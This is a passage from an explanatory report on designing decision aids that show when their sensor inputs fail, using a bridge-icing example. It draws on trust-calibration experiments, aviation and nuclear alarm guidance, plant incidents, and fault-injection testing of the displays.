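| Probe lost | Twice as common | 57% | 9.0% |
| Camera covered | As common as on other nights | 25% | 1.6% |
| Camera covered | Three times as common | 50% | 4.5% |

Because of the link, a warning given with the probe lost is more likely to be right than one given when everything is working. Snow on the camera no longer gives the officer a reason to doubt warnings, because the extra false warnings and the extra ice cancel out. But with the camera covered, the chance of ice when the aid gives no warning rises above 4%, so the officer should close the bridge whether or not the aid warns of ice. A rule that a covered camera affects only compliance would therefore be wrong, and following it could leave an icy bridge open.

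Missing data can also be evidence that a hazard is absent. If the probe's data connection fails mostly during maintenance on mild nights, and dropouts are half as common on icy nights, the chance of ice during a dropout is 2.4% and the bridge can stay open. Similarly, the sepsis program described earlier returned "indeterminate" more often for patients without sepsis.

An officer could also count the same evidence twice. If the radar is working and shows snow, the aid has already allowed for the snow, so the covered camera adds less information than the table suggests. The full correction is right only when the fault provides information that the other inputs and the forecast do not.

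Records may not show whether probe failures are linked to ice. If the probe fails on 50 of 1,000 nights, about five of those 50 would be icy with no link, and about nine if the probe were twice as likely to fail on icy nights. But even with no link, nine or more would be icy about 6% of the time, and 1,000 winter nights is roughly ten years of data. A designer will often have to judge from how the equipment fails. Where cold or wet weather is a plausible cause, assuming a link is safer, because leaving an icy bridge open does much more harm than closing a dry one.

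### Whether people adjust as the calculation says

Officers will not work through Bayes' rule while on duty, so it matters how close their unaided judgment comes to it. Meyer sorts the influences on people's responses to warnings into normative, task and operator factors. The arithmetic above covers only the normative factors, which determine how an ideal decision-maker would respond.

In an early test, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students look for a signal on a screen with help from a warning light. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the continuous information the students were judging. If the bridge aid draws its ice warnings on the temperature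 graph, an officer may find it hard to disregard them after a fault has made them meaningless.

People can also give good cues too little weight. In the final round of Wiczorek and colleagues' digit-search task, students with the more accurate cues scored 2.39 on a scale of how well they told targets from non-targets, where 0 is guessing. They would have scored 3.03 by ignoring the images and following the cues. With the less accurate cues, practised students scored only slightly higher than with no cues (1.46 against 1.41).

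Telling people the error rates seems to help. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on the soldiers' identification device mentioned earlier. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose unit isn't working, so the soldier can't tell a fault from a possible threat.

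The chance that someone who doesn't reply is a friend depends on how often the helmet units fail. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If 10% of the friends' units have failed, 55 people don't reply, and 9% of them are friends. If 40% have failed, 70 people don't reply, and 29% of them are friends. The soldier can't tell from the device which failure rate applies, because a missing reply looks the same in both cases.

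Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people would trust and use the device appropriately if they were told how reliable it was. They measured this by comparing each participant's readiness to fire with the best possible level, given the proportion of enemies and the payoff for each outcome. The 4% threshold for the bridge comes from the same kind of calculation.

Participants struggled to estimate the device's reliability themselves. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to use it, but beliefs about its reliability were only weakly related to use. When participants were told the true reliability, their trust and use became appropriate. A later experiment in the same programme displayed the reliability as a graphic that degraded, and participants became better at telling friends from enemies.

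This supports giving the duty officer figures such as "without the probe, the aid misses 4 icy nights in 10". An officer can't easily learn that figure from experience, because ice is rare and the probe may fail only a few times a winter. It has to come from tests with the probe disconnected.

### People who kept using a failing drone

A reliability figure that changes during a task may have less effect. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect automatically or judge the picture themselves.

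In good weather the drone's automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, the view darkened and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. People who inspected the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time in the storm, so anyone using the automatic inspection should have switched to manual. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout, and its reading dropped when the storm began.

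Participants in four of the five groups also got a prompt when they seemed to trust the drone too much. The program judged this from their choices, without trying to measure trust. If a person chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more accurate, and had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, the prompt appeared just after they pressed the "Auto" button.

| Prompt | Chose manual, good weather | Chose manual, storm | Correct in the storm |
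|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people did not significantly change how often they chose manual inspection when the storm began, although they could hear thunder and see the darkness and the falling indicator. All four groups with prompts chose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than before it, but only the group with the written message chose it significantly more often than the group without prompts. The evidence for the other three prompts is therefore weak. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because it mentioned the choice, while the others only signalled caution.

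Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On a separate measure of how well people told potholes from clear road, the group with the written message did significantly better than the one without prompts. The accuracy figures are consistent with the change in behaviour. If people are right 86% of the time by hand and the drone is right 50%, choosing manual on 63% of checkpoints should give about 73% correct, and choosing it on 22% should give about 58%, both close to the observed results.

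The experiment shows that this continuous indicator wasn't enough by itself in a short task. It doesn't show that such an indicator is useless, because every group had one. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from a continuous confidence graph, and Okamura and Yamada accept that people might have learned what the indicator meant if the storm had lasted longer. Some participants may also have kept using the drone to save time, because manual inspection was slower and the task was timed. The results come from the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. Another 78 flew the drone off course and didn't finish, which left the groups small and uneven.

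A more recent experiment, reported in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), found no benefit from prompts. Participants managed missions for uncrewed vehicles by accepting or rejecting automated advice. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not make people better at telling when to use the advice, but a display that revealed more about the automation did. That display also led to faster decisions and a lower workload.

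In the drone task, the message prompted people to reconsider a choice they had just made, and the one obvious alternative was usually right. In the vehicle task, the message told people to take more care, but they still had to work out whether the advice was correct. Telling the bridge officer to "use caution, sensor fault" resembles the vehicle message, which failed. "Probe lost: check the road before leaving the bridge open" is closer to the drone message, which worked. However, neither experiment tested operators in real control rooms, and none of the studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey of trust calibration took place in the field.

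### Distrust that spreads to working functions

An officer can also react too strongly. In the covered-camera calculation, the aid's silence is still dependable if the fault has no link to ice, but the officer may stop relying on it anyway, as the students in the digit-search task did when too many "threat" cues were wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues report that earlier experiments also found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while missed targets reduced only reliance. They suggest that people may fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, and that any fault therefore makes them less willing to relax when the aid is silent.

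Over 1,000 nights with the camera covered, an officer who follows the aid closes the bridge 360 times and leaves it open on 10 icy nights, at a total cost of 610 units. An officer who no longer trusts the aid when it gives no ice alert closes the bridge every night, at a cost of 1,000 units. The unnecessary distrust adds 390 units, equivalent to 390 extra closures, and for most of them the officer would have no sign of having made a mistake.

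If a fault makes the aid's silence unreliable, the same reaction would be right, because closing every night costs less than following the aid without its probe. Following the aid costs 1,150 units, of which 150 are for the closures and 1,000 for the 40 icy nights it misses. A message that named the affected output, such as "warnings less certain, silence still valid", could help the officer respond differently to the two faults. The message would have to account for any link between the fault and the weather.

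### Distrust that outlasts the fault

Once the camera is clean, the officer should go back to using the aid as before, but people tend to do this slowly, as Seppelt and Lee's drivers did after rain. Crews who have had false terrain warnings caused by GPS interference may also doubt later ones. Short cites research by Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) in which people still trusted an unreliable system too little after it had become more reliable. In Short's own experiments, 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school for snow, and they tended to rely too little on a forecast that was right 90% of the time.

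Some doubt after a repair is sensible, because the repair may have failed. But the officer should close the bridge only if the chance that the probe is still broken is about 80% or more. If that chance is 50%, silence leaves a 3% chance of ice, and the bridge can stay open.

Routine use of the aid is a slow way for an officer to learn whether a repaired probe works. In this example, the aid gives false warnings on 10% of ice-free nights whether or not the probe works, so those nights provide no evidence about the repair. Icy nights do provide evidence, because the aid detects 90% of them with a working probe and 60% without one. Each icy night on which the aid gives a warning therefore multiplies the odds that the probe is working by 1.5. An officer who starts at even odds would need warnings on six icy nights in a row to be at least 90% sure, and it takes about 60 nights to get six icy ones.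 A technician with a handheld thermometer could find out in minutes whether the probe works.

Okamura and Yamada describe a similar trap, in which people need new evidence to correct their trust but often can't get it until they change what they are doing. Someone who never uses the automatic inspection won't find out that it has recovered. For the bridge, the aid could keep recording what it would have advised while the officer isn't using it, and show that record beside the patrol's findings. The record would also reveal a failed repair, so it could lower the officer's trust as well as raise it.

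People can keep relying on advice they say they distrust. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice. In the one that deliberately introduced errors, people's stated trust fell further than their use of the advice, and they continued to over-rely on it. Fike and colleagues add that users may blame a failure on temporary outside conditions, which slows their response. That explanation is especially tempting when the cause really is temporary, such as fog, even if the aid will fail again in the next fog.

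Trust also changes more than use when an aid becomes more reliable. A 2024 analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Short cites, combined results from many experiments and found that trust rose about twice as much. In the Canadian research, how the identification device was switched on and the form of its feedback affected people's trust but generally not how much they relied on it. A designer who asks officers how far they trust the aid after a fault could therefore misjudge whether they will close the bridge.

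### Recommending an action instead of a level of trust

If trust and action can change independently, a message that aims only to adjust trust may not lead to the right decision. Raees and Papangelis favour judging people by whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Attempts to improve this ability have had mixed results. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect.

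It is also hard to base a decision on a level of trust. The officer can't tell from "Trust reduced to 87%" whether to close the bridge. Even the right probability can mislead, because a 4.7% chance of ice sounds small. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference paper on road-salting decisions, describes a concern that information about uncertainty may make people more reluctant to act when a precaution is worthwhile at low probabilities. The duty officer is in that position whenever the chance of ice is between 4% and 50%.

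The designer can do the calculation in advance and include other actions. Suppose sending a patrol costs 0.7 units, the patrol always recognises ice, and it reports before traffic is at risk. If it finds ice, the officer closes the bridge for one more unit. With faults unrelated to ice, the average costs are:

| Condition | Aid's output | Leave open | Close | Send patrol | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
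| All working | Warning | 12.5 | 1 | 1.20 | Close |
| All working | Silence | 0.30 | 1 | 0.71 | Leave open |
| Probe lost | Warning | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | Close |
| Probe lost | Silence | 1.18 | 1 | 0.75 | Send patrol |
| Camera covered | Warning | 6.25 | 1 | 0.95 | Send patrol |
| Camera covered | Silence | 0.39 | 1 | 0.72 | Leave open |

With a patrol available, both faults change the decision. The officer should send the patrol to check the bridge if the probe is lost and there is no warning, or if the camera is covered and there is a warning. The second result is fragile because the patrol saves only 0.05 units. If covered cameras are three times as common on icy nights, a warning again means a 50% chance of ice, and the officer should close the bridge at once.

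Recommending an action also has drawbacks. The recommendation depends on the designer's earlier estimates of how much harm each choice would do, and the officer may know that tonight is different. If the bridge is the only route to a hospital and closing it would do three times the usual harm, the threshold rises to 12%. The officer could then justifiably leave the bridge open when there is no warning and the probe's reading is missing, even if dropouts are linked to freezing weather and the chance of ice is 9%. A recommendation is also a command, and in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions.

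Recommendations given without probabilities can also lose influence over time. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment published in *Management Science*, compared forecasts given as probabilities, as recommendations, or as both. Probabilities were better than recommendations at getting people to take the precaution. Because the plain recommendations sounded certain, false alarms undermined them more. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how risk figures lead to the recommendation could replace showing the figures.

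For the bridge, this favours showing the action first and the risk beside it, for example "Send patrol before leaving the bridge open. Probe lost: chance of ice about 1 in 20, normally 1 in 80." The officer can follow the instruction without doing arithmetic, and can overrule it when the usual costs don't apply. If the road authority has good reason to think its probes fail more often in freezing weather, the display should show about 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 20.

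## Setting the strength, wording and timing of alerts

An instruction such as "Send patrol before leaving the bridge open" helps only if the duty officer notices it in time. For each fault, the designer has to decide how early to alert the officer and whether to use an unobtrusive mark beside the value, a message or a sound.

### Choosing between a mark, a message and a sound

The choice of alert depends on whether the fault changes what the officer should do and, if so, how soon. The US rule for airliners ranks alerts in a similar way (FAA, 2022). A warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution for immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory for awareness and perhaps a later response (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013). When the FAA proposed the rule in 2009, it said that conditions the crew doesn't need to know about should not trigger an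 alert.

| Effect of the fault | Aviation level | On the bridge display | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in the action | No alert | Mark on the value | Probe lost, road at 8 °C |
| May change the action later | Advisory | Message without a sound | Radar lost on a dry night, snow forecast for the morning |
| Changes the action, with some time to spare | Caution | Message and one short sound | Probe lost, wet road at 1.5 °C |
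| Changes the action at once | Warning | Message and a sound that repeats until the officer responds | Probe lost, wet road at 0.5 °C |

A sound can reach an officer who is looking elsewhere. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) covers a requirement that warnings and cautions use cues for two different senses, and driving research suggests that a second cue speeds up responses. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take back control from automated cars. In one experiment they cite, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds on average to respond to a visual request and 1.97 seconds when a sound came with it. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 14 metres in the time saved. Adding vibration as a third cue made almost no further difference.

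A sound shared by many faults only prompts the operator to look for a message. Under U.S. Department of Transportation guidance, a warning therefore needs its own signal if it is too urgent for a general light and tone.

The nuclear guidelines from the NRC review also recommend grading alerts "based on the need for the operator's action", with an alarm when immediate action is necessary. A working design can fall short of this, as the review's analysis of a digital feedwater system shows. The analysis covers 22 ways one controller could fail while regulating the flow of water to a steam generator. In five of them, the system stops adjusting the main valve automatically, and the reactor may shut down unless the operators take over. The control room displays show some sign of each of these five failures, but no alarm sounds for any of them.

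Eight of the other failures leave no sign on the displays. Automatic control keeps working, so the operators don't need to act immediately, but the system has lost a function that it may need when something else goes wrong. At the Perry plant in Ohio in 2007, for example, a power supply had weakened while its status light still showed normal. When a second supply failed, the weak one couldn't carry the load, the main feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. A fault like this doesn't need an audible alert, but a message to the maintenance staff could have prompted them to replace the supply in time.

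### What the message should contain

A useful message covers what is lost, what the aid can no longer do, and what to do now. In one of the five feedwater failures, the only message is "MFV Fail", on the display of a backup controller. MFV stands for main feedwater valve. With the template, the message could become:

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| What is lost | "Automatic control of feedwater valve A lost at 14:05." |
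| What the system can no longer do | "Valve will not respond to changes in steam generator level." |
| What to do now | "Control the valve by hand from the backup controller." |

A trained operator may know that "MFV Fail" means all this, but has to remember it while dealing with whatever else is happening. The new wording takes longer to read, so the display could put the action first, in larger type, when time is short. The "Pull up" alert leaves out the explanation because a pilot close to the ground has no time for it.

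The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020) supports this division of content. NRC staff use these guidelines to judge control-room designs, though a plant can depart from them if it justifies the difference. When a fault reported to maintenance staff also affects operations, operators should get a separate message about the operational impact and how to respond, while the technical details go to the people who will repair the fault. At FirstEnergy, by contrast, only the IT staff got a message.

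If the designer can't fill in the last part of the template with something for the officer to do, prepare for or avoid, a mark on the value is probably enough without an alert. The second part is usually the hardest to write, because the designer has to know how the aid behaves without that input.

### Working out a timing budget

The earlier cost calculation for the bridge assumed that the patrol reports before traffic is at risk. A timing budget checks this by adding up every delay between the fault and the completed action and comparing the total with the time before harm.

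Suppose the probe fails when the deck is wet and the road is at 1.5 °C. At the cooling rate used earlier, 2 °C an hour, it could freeze in 45 minutes. The officer looks at the screen at least every 20 minutes.

| Step | Message only | Message and sound |
|---|---|---|
| The aid detects the fault | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| The officer notices the alert | Up to 20 min | 0.5 min |
| The officer understands it and decides | 2 min | 2 min |
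| A patrol drives to the bridge and measures the road | 20 min | 20 min |
| The officer closes the bridge if necessary | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total | 52.5 min | 33 min |
| Time left before the road could freeze | −7.5 min | 12 min |

With the message alone, the bridge could be icy and open for several minutes. The sound leaves 12 minutes to spare. The same figures show how the alert should change with the last reading before the fault:

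| Last reading on a wet road | Earliest the road could freeze | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.75 °C | After more than 52 min | A silent message, then a patrol |
| 1.1 to 1.75 °C | After 33 to 52 min | A sound, then a patrol |
| 0.45 to 1.1 °C | After 13 to 33 min | A sound, then closing the bridge without waiting for a patrol |
| Below 0.45 °C | Within about 13 min | No alert is early enough |

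In the last case, even an officer who responds at once can't close the bridge in time. The aid could switch on "ice possible" signs on the approach roads as soon as the probe fails. Alternatively, the road authority could require closing the bridge whenever a wet road cools to 0.5 °C, whether or not the probe is working. Either choice will sometimes disrupt traffic unnecessarily.

Drivers have only seconds to take over, and the time they need varies widely. Liang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across earlier studies, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers typically took far longer than the average, so an alert that allowed only the average time would leave them too little.

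Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second in fog, and its cameras can detect a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If detection and alerting take one second and the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the car covers 111 metres before the brakes come on. With the firm braking assumed earlier, it needs another 64 metres to stop, for a total of 175 metres. If the driver takes six seconds to respond, the total is 274 metres.

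An alert about the stopped vehicle therefore comes too late for both drivers, so the car has to respond to the fog instead. If the car slows to 18 metres per second (about 40 mph), even the driver who takes six seconds to respond can stop within 150 metres.

A request for the driver to take over can come too early. The studies that Liang and colleagues collected suggest allowing between 5 and 15 seconds, which leaves about six seconds on average after a typical driver has responded. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may see no reason for it and take it for a false alarm. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes predicting how long the driver will need in the situation and adding a reserve with an upper limit. An underestimate could still leave a slow driver with too little time.

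Alerting operators to the cause before the input fails also gives them more time to respond. At the Browns Ferry 3 reactor in Alabama in 2006, heavy traffic on a computer network disabled the controllers of two pumps that circulate cooling water, and the operators had to shut down the reactor. The displays had not shown them that the network was overloaded. The NRC review concludes that a warning that communications were slowing would have led the operators to take manual action on the pumps. The warning would have helped only if the overload built up slowly enough for them to respond.

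### When one fault marks a dozen inputs

Suppose the officer is responsible for four bridges, and all twelve of their inputs arrive over one network link. When the link fails, the camera checks trigger after a few seconds, the probe checks after 30 seconds and the radar checks after ten minutes, once the last pictures are too old. If each input has its own alert, the officer gets twelve messages in three bursts, with no mention of the link. Reading and acknowledging them takes two minutes at ten seconds each.

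Each of the twelve alerts may be reasonable by itself, but together they may be too many. The U.S. Department of Transportation guidance warns that in cockpits every sound can follow the designer's rules and yet "the number of alerts may be unacceptable". NUREG-0700 recommends testing the system with operators under conditions that set off many alarms at once, but it sets no target for reducing the number of alarms.

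When one event always leads to a series of other alarms, the NRC guidelines allow the display to show only the main alarm, provided the operators still understand the situation. The other alarms should be suppressed, which in the guidelines means they stay available on request, and not filtered, which means they are removed altogether. On the bridge display, the twelve values should also keep their own marks, because an officer checking the temperature at bridge 3 may not have read the message about the link.

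To group the alerts, the aid needs a list of the inputs that use each link, and a heartbeat for the link itself. The order in which alerts arrive is a poor guide to their cause. Many nuclear plants highlight the first alarm in a group to help operators find what started a shutdown, but NUREG-0700 cautions that this works less well when some measurements respond more slowly than others. In the bridge example, the camera alerts arrive first only because the cameras have the shortest time limit.

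The aid can mark each value immediately but hold the sound for five seconds while it checks the link. It then sends one message:

"Link to bridges 1–4 lost at 02:14. No ice advice for these bridges. Close bridge 2 now (wet, last reading 0.8 °C). Send patrol to bridge 3 (wet, 1.4 °C). Bridges 1 and 4 dry: no action yet."

The message lists the bridges separately because they need different actions. NUREG-0700 advises against combining alarms in such cases unless the operator can readily see which condition applies. It also recommends that a combined alarm take the priority of its most urgent member, and that it flash and sound again if a new problem is added to the group. For example, if the patrol is late and bridge 3 could soon freeze, the officer needs a new alert even after acknowledging the first.

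Grouping can also hide a second fault. If a probe cable breaks while the link is down, the aid will attribute the missing reading to the link. Once the link is working again, any input that is still missing needs its own alert.

At the Uljin 3 reactor in South Korea, a software error in a network module corrupted data, and pumps started and valves moved without a command. The operators dealt with the incident safely. The plant later corrected the error and added a control-room alarm for the shared cause, a possible network failure. It also wrote a procedure for responding to such failures.

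### Acknowledgement, flickering faults and recovery

Acknowledging an alert should mean only that someone has seen it. Under NUREG-0700, the alarm then changes its appearance, for example from flashing to steady, and stays on the display until the condition clears. Operators should be able to acknowledge an alarm only where they can read its message. A separate control silences the sound, so that operators can stop the noise before reading the messages. If the sound stops by itself, a reminder should continue until an operator acknowledges the alarm. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver chirped for one second and gave no reminder.

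A single input that keeps failing and recovering can produce a flood of alerts. If the probe's link drops out for 45 seconds every three minutes, the officer gets 20 failure notices and 20 recovery notices an hour with the 30-second timer. If the aid waits for ten minutes of steady data before announcing a recovery, the officer gets one failure notice, then one recovery notice when the link is finally stable. For alarms that come and go, NUREG-0700 suggests either a delay like this or separate limits for raising and clearing the alarm, as with the bridge camera.

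Delaying an alert can also hide a fault. If the link drops out for 20 seconds every minute, the 30-second timer never runs out, and the officer gets no alert even though a third of the data is missing. The aid should also count missed messages over a longer period and report an unstable link.

The officer should get a notice when a recovery changes what they should do. NUREG-0700 recommends a distinct visual signal and a short sound when operators need to know at once that a condition has cleared, but not for every alarm. The notice for a bridge could be "Bridge 3 probe back since 02:41, steady for 10 min. Road now −0.5 °C." The cockpit rule requires an alert to be removed once its condition ends. To follow that principle, the display can replace "Probe lost" with "Probe back, checking" during the ten-minute wait.

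Operators also need to know when a recovery is incomplete. At the North Anna 2 reactor in Virginia in June 2007, a failed diode needlessly set off an emergency cooling system. The operators tried to reset both halves of the system, but only one responded, and they didn't know why. A relief valve opened and closed about 50 times, and 2,800 gallons of reactor coolant flowed into the basement of the containment building. Staff cleared the signal the next morning by removing fuses. According to the NRC review, the operators would have tried other actions much sooner if there had been an indication that the logic had not reset.

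### The case for and against quieter alerts

The main argument for quieter alerts is that people stop responding to alarms that are often false. The NRC guidelines in NUREG-0700 warn that this is especially likely when operators are busy with demanding tasks. Loud sounds can also startle and irritate people, and the guidelines note that designers tend to make them louder than necessary. In a quiet control room, 10 decibels above the background noise is generally adequate. On some alarm systems, people can jam a button in the "silence" position by wedging an object beside it. The guidelines recommend preventing this, but also designing the alarms so that operators are less tempted to do it.

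However, people can miss a quiet alert when it matters, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did. Tesla's change to a silent yellow alert carries the same risk. NUREG-0700 cautions that raising an alarm's limit or delaying it may deprive operators of information they need. It suggests basing the alarm instead on how fast a reading is changing or when it will reach its limit, much like the bridge's timing budget.

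A designer can often reduce nuisance indications without making important alerts quieter. The probe detector described earlier raises 59 flags in 1,000 nights, of which 40 are true. Suppose the probe's reading affects the decision on one night in five, and that failures and false flags are each as likely on those nights as on any other.

| When the alert makes a sound | Sounds in 1,000 nights | True and relevant | Nuisance indications |
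|---|---|---|---|
| For every flag | 59 | 8 | 51 |
| Only when the reading affects the decision | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The second rule removes four-fifths of the sounds but keeps all eight that the officer needs. Making the detector less sensitive would also reduce the number of sounds, but it could miss some of those eight. The second rule relies on the other inputs to determine whether the probe matters. If those inputs are not enough to determine this, the aid should make the sound.

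The plant events support an alert for any fault that changes the required action. For other faults, the evidence for using a sound is weak, and a mark or a written message is the better choice. The events aren't enough to decide how loud alerts should be, because event reports reveal missing alerts better than they record how many useless ones a crew had learned to ignore.

When a system rarely gives alerts, it is also harder to notice that they have stopped working. NUREG-0700 recommends that nuclear alarm panels stay dark at full power unless something needs the operators' attention, so a failed panel like the one described earlier can go unnoticed. That panel was at the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey (Lochbaum, 2013, *Fission Stories #132*). NRC inspectors found that its alarms had been out for about an hour and a half on 13 December 1992, most likely because someone on the shift had typed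 the wrong keys.

At 1:00 a.m. on 17 October, all the main control-room alarms at the Callaway plant in Missouri were out of action. NRC inspectors reported that the operators didn't know, and that engineers discovered the failure more than two days later while reviewing plant data. According to an NRC study, it was the third loss of control-room alarms that year.

NUREG-0700 recommends a prompt indication when an alarm system fails and notes that plants normally run a simple test once a shift. The bridge officer could do the same by triggering a test alert at the start of each night and checking that the message and the sound arrive.

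## Testing whether the indicators work

A nightly test alert shows only that the message and the sound reach the duty officer's desk. Whoever approves the design also needs evidence from people using it that a busy officer will notice an alert, work out which advice to doubt and get a patrol to the bridge in time.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that an auditor could use a checklist, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button, without learning whether the oversight works. An auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they catch its errors, but this takes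 far more resources and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

Input-status indicators nearly always leave doubt about whether they work. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* had four separate signals and would have done well on most checklists.

### Injecting the faults

Fault injection means removing or falsifying a system's data to see what happens. The tester should insert each fault as close to the sensor as possible, for example by replacing the probe's signal. Switching on the warning at the screen would not test the detector or the status codes, which may also fail.

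| Fault | How to inject it in a bridge simulator | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Cut the probe's signal at 01:40 | Dashes replace the temperature within 30 seconds |
| Frozen value | Keep sending the same radar picture | The age on the display keeps rising |
| Gradual degradation | Cover a little more of the camera image every minute for two hours | The distance covered shrinks, and an alert sounds at the limit |
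| Plausible wrong value | Add 2 °C to every probe reading | A comparison with other sensors raises a flag, unless this fault is on the list of known gaps |

In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inject similar faults into simulated traffic, where cars receive data by radio from traffic lights and from one another. Besides stale data and plausible but wrong data, they test information that was never sent, perhaps because the other car has no transmitter. The bridge equivalent is ice on a stretch of deck that no sensor covers. No fault detector will flag it, so the test should include a night with such ice to see whether officers know where the aid's coverage ends.

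A test fault also has to keep the indicator on screen long enough for the operator to notice it. Wu and colleagues calculate this time before running a scenario. Suppose the bridge aid gets a radar picture every five minutes, each one arrives a minute after the scan, and the display marks a picture as stale ten minutes after its scan. If the tester removes one picture, the mark appears for only one minute and the officer may never see it. Removing six in a row keeps it on the screen for 26 minutes.

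A bad outcome during a fault can have another cause. Wu and colleagues run each scenario with one car that acts on the faulty messages and another that acts on the true state of the traffic. They attribute a failure to the messages only if the first car fails and the second stays safe. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses a similar baseline for car electronics, a fault-free "golden run". Software can repeat the same night exactly, but an officer would remember the first run. The tester can instead give the same night to two comparable groups of officers, one with the fault and one without.

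### Separating the mark from the quality of the advice

If the advice were wrong every time a mark appeared, officers could pass the test by rejecting all marked advice. If it were right whenever the inputs looked healthy, they could pass the rest by obeying. The test therefore needs all four combinations:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs look healthy | An ordinary night. The officer should follow the advice | The probe reads 2 °C too warm and the aid gives no warning, but the camera shows frost. The officer should send a patrol |
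| Display marks an input as doubtful | The radar is lost, but the road is at 8 °C. The officer should carry on as usual | The probe is lost, the estimate from the weather station is too warm, and the aid gives no warning. The officer should send a patrol |

The top right-hand case tests whether officers who get used to seeing faults marked start to assume that unmarked values are always correct and stop looking at the camera. Comparing them with officers who use the old display, without marks, would show whether this happens. The test is fair only if the simulator gives officers some other clue to the fault, such as the frost.

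### Running the test

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) sets out how the agency reviews tests of complete nuclear control rooms. Much of it suits a smaller system:

1. Write down the pass limits before the test begins.
2. Appoint testers who had no part in the design.
3. Recruit working officers. Leave out anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier trials, and anyone chosen for being especially good.
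4. Train them as the road authority will train its staff, until their performance stops improving, but don't rehearse the test nights.
5. Try the whole test on people who won't take part in the real one.
6. Give each officer a similar range of nights, in varying order. With only a few officers, plan this by hand, because random allocation balances the groups only when there are many.
7. Read everyone the same briefing. It shouldn't reveal which inputs will fail or when.

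The simulator should reproduce the delays, noise and lighting of the real control room, and include equipment that the test nights don't require. The officer should also do the usual work, such as watching the other three bridges, answering the phone and keeping the log.

The two Halden crews tended to miss failed instruments when they were busy with something else. According to the NRC review, they typically found a fault after someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other indicators. Sometimes they found one by opening a valve and seeing that a reading didn't respond. A simulator test would make the indicator look worse than it is if colleagues were absent and patrols never reported back, because the officer couldn't use these methods, and better than it is if the officer had nothing else to do.

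Published research is a weak substitute for testing the indicators, because 20 of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices as participants.

### Four things to measure

| Measure | How to record it | A good result on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The officer noticed | Time from the fault to the first sign of awareness, such as a remark or a click on the value | "The probe's gone," 40 seconds after the dashes appear |
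| The officer understood which function the fault affected | A question at the end of the night | "I could still act on a warning, but silence meant less" |
| The officer took the right action in time | Time of the completed action, compared with the deadline from the timing budget | The patrol reports before the road could freeze |
| The officer returned to normal use | Time from confirmed recovery until the officer uses the advice as before | The officer resumes the advice when the display offers it |

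Testers have to ask the question about understanding at the end, because asking it during the shift would reveal the fault. The third and fourth measures are the natural ones for deciding whether the design passes. The first two help to explain a failure, since an officer who never saw the dashes needs a different remedy from one who saw them and thought the camera was broken. They also help to identify successes that were due to luck, since an officer may close the bridge because the night is cold, without having noticed that the probe was dead.

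Questionnaires are much cheaper, and designers often ask operators how far they trust a display. But stated trust can differ from actual use, and Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Two officers could both rate their trust at 4 out of 7 after a probe failure, yet one might send a patrol while the other left the bridge open. The rating also doesn't show whether the action came in time. Ratings can still help explain behaviour, for example if officers ignore a mark because they think it is usually false.

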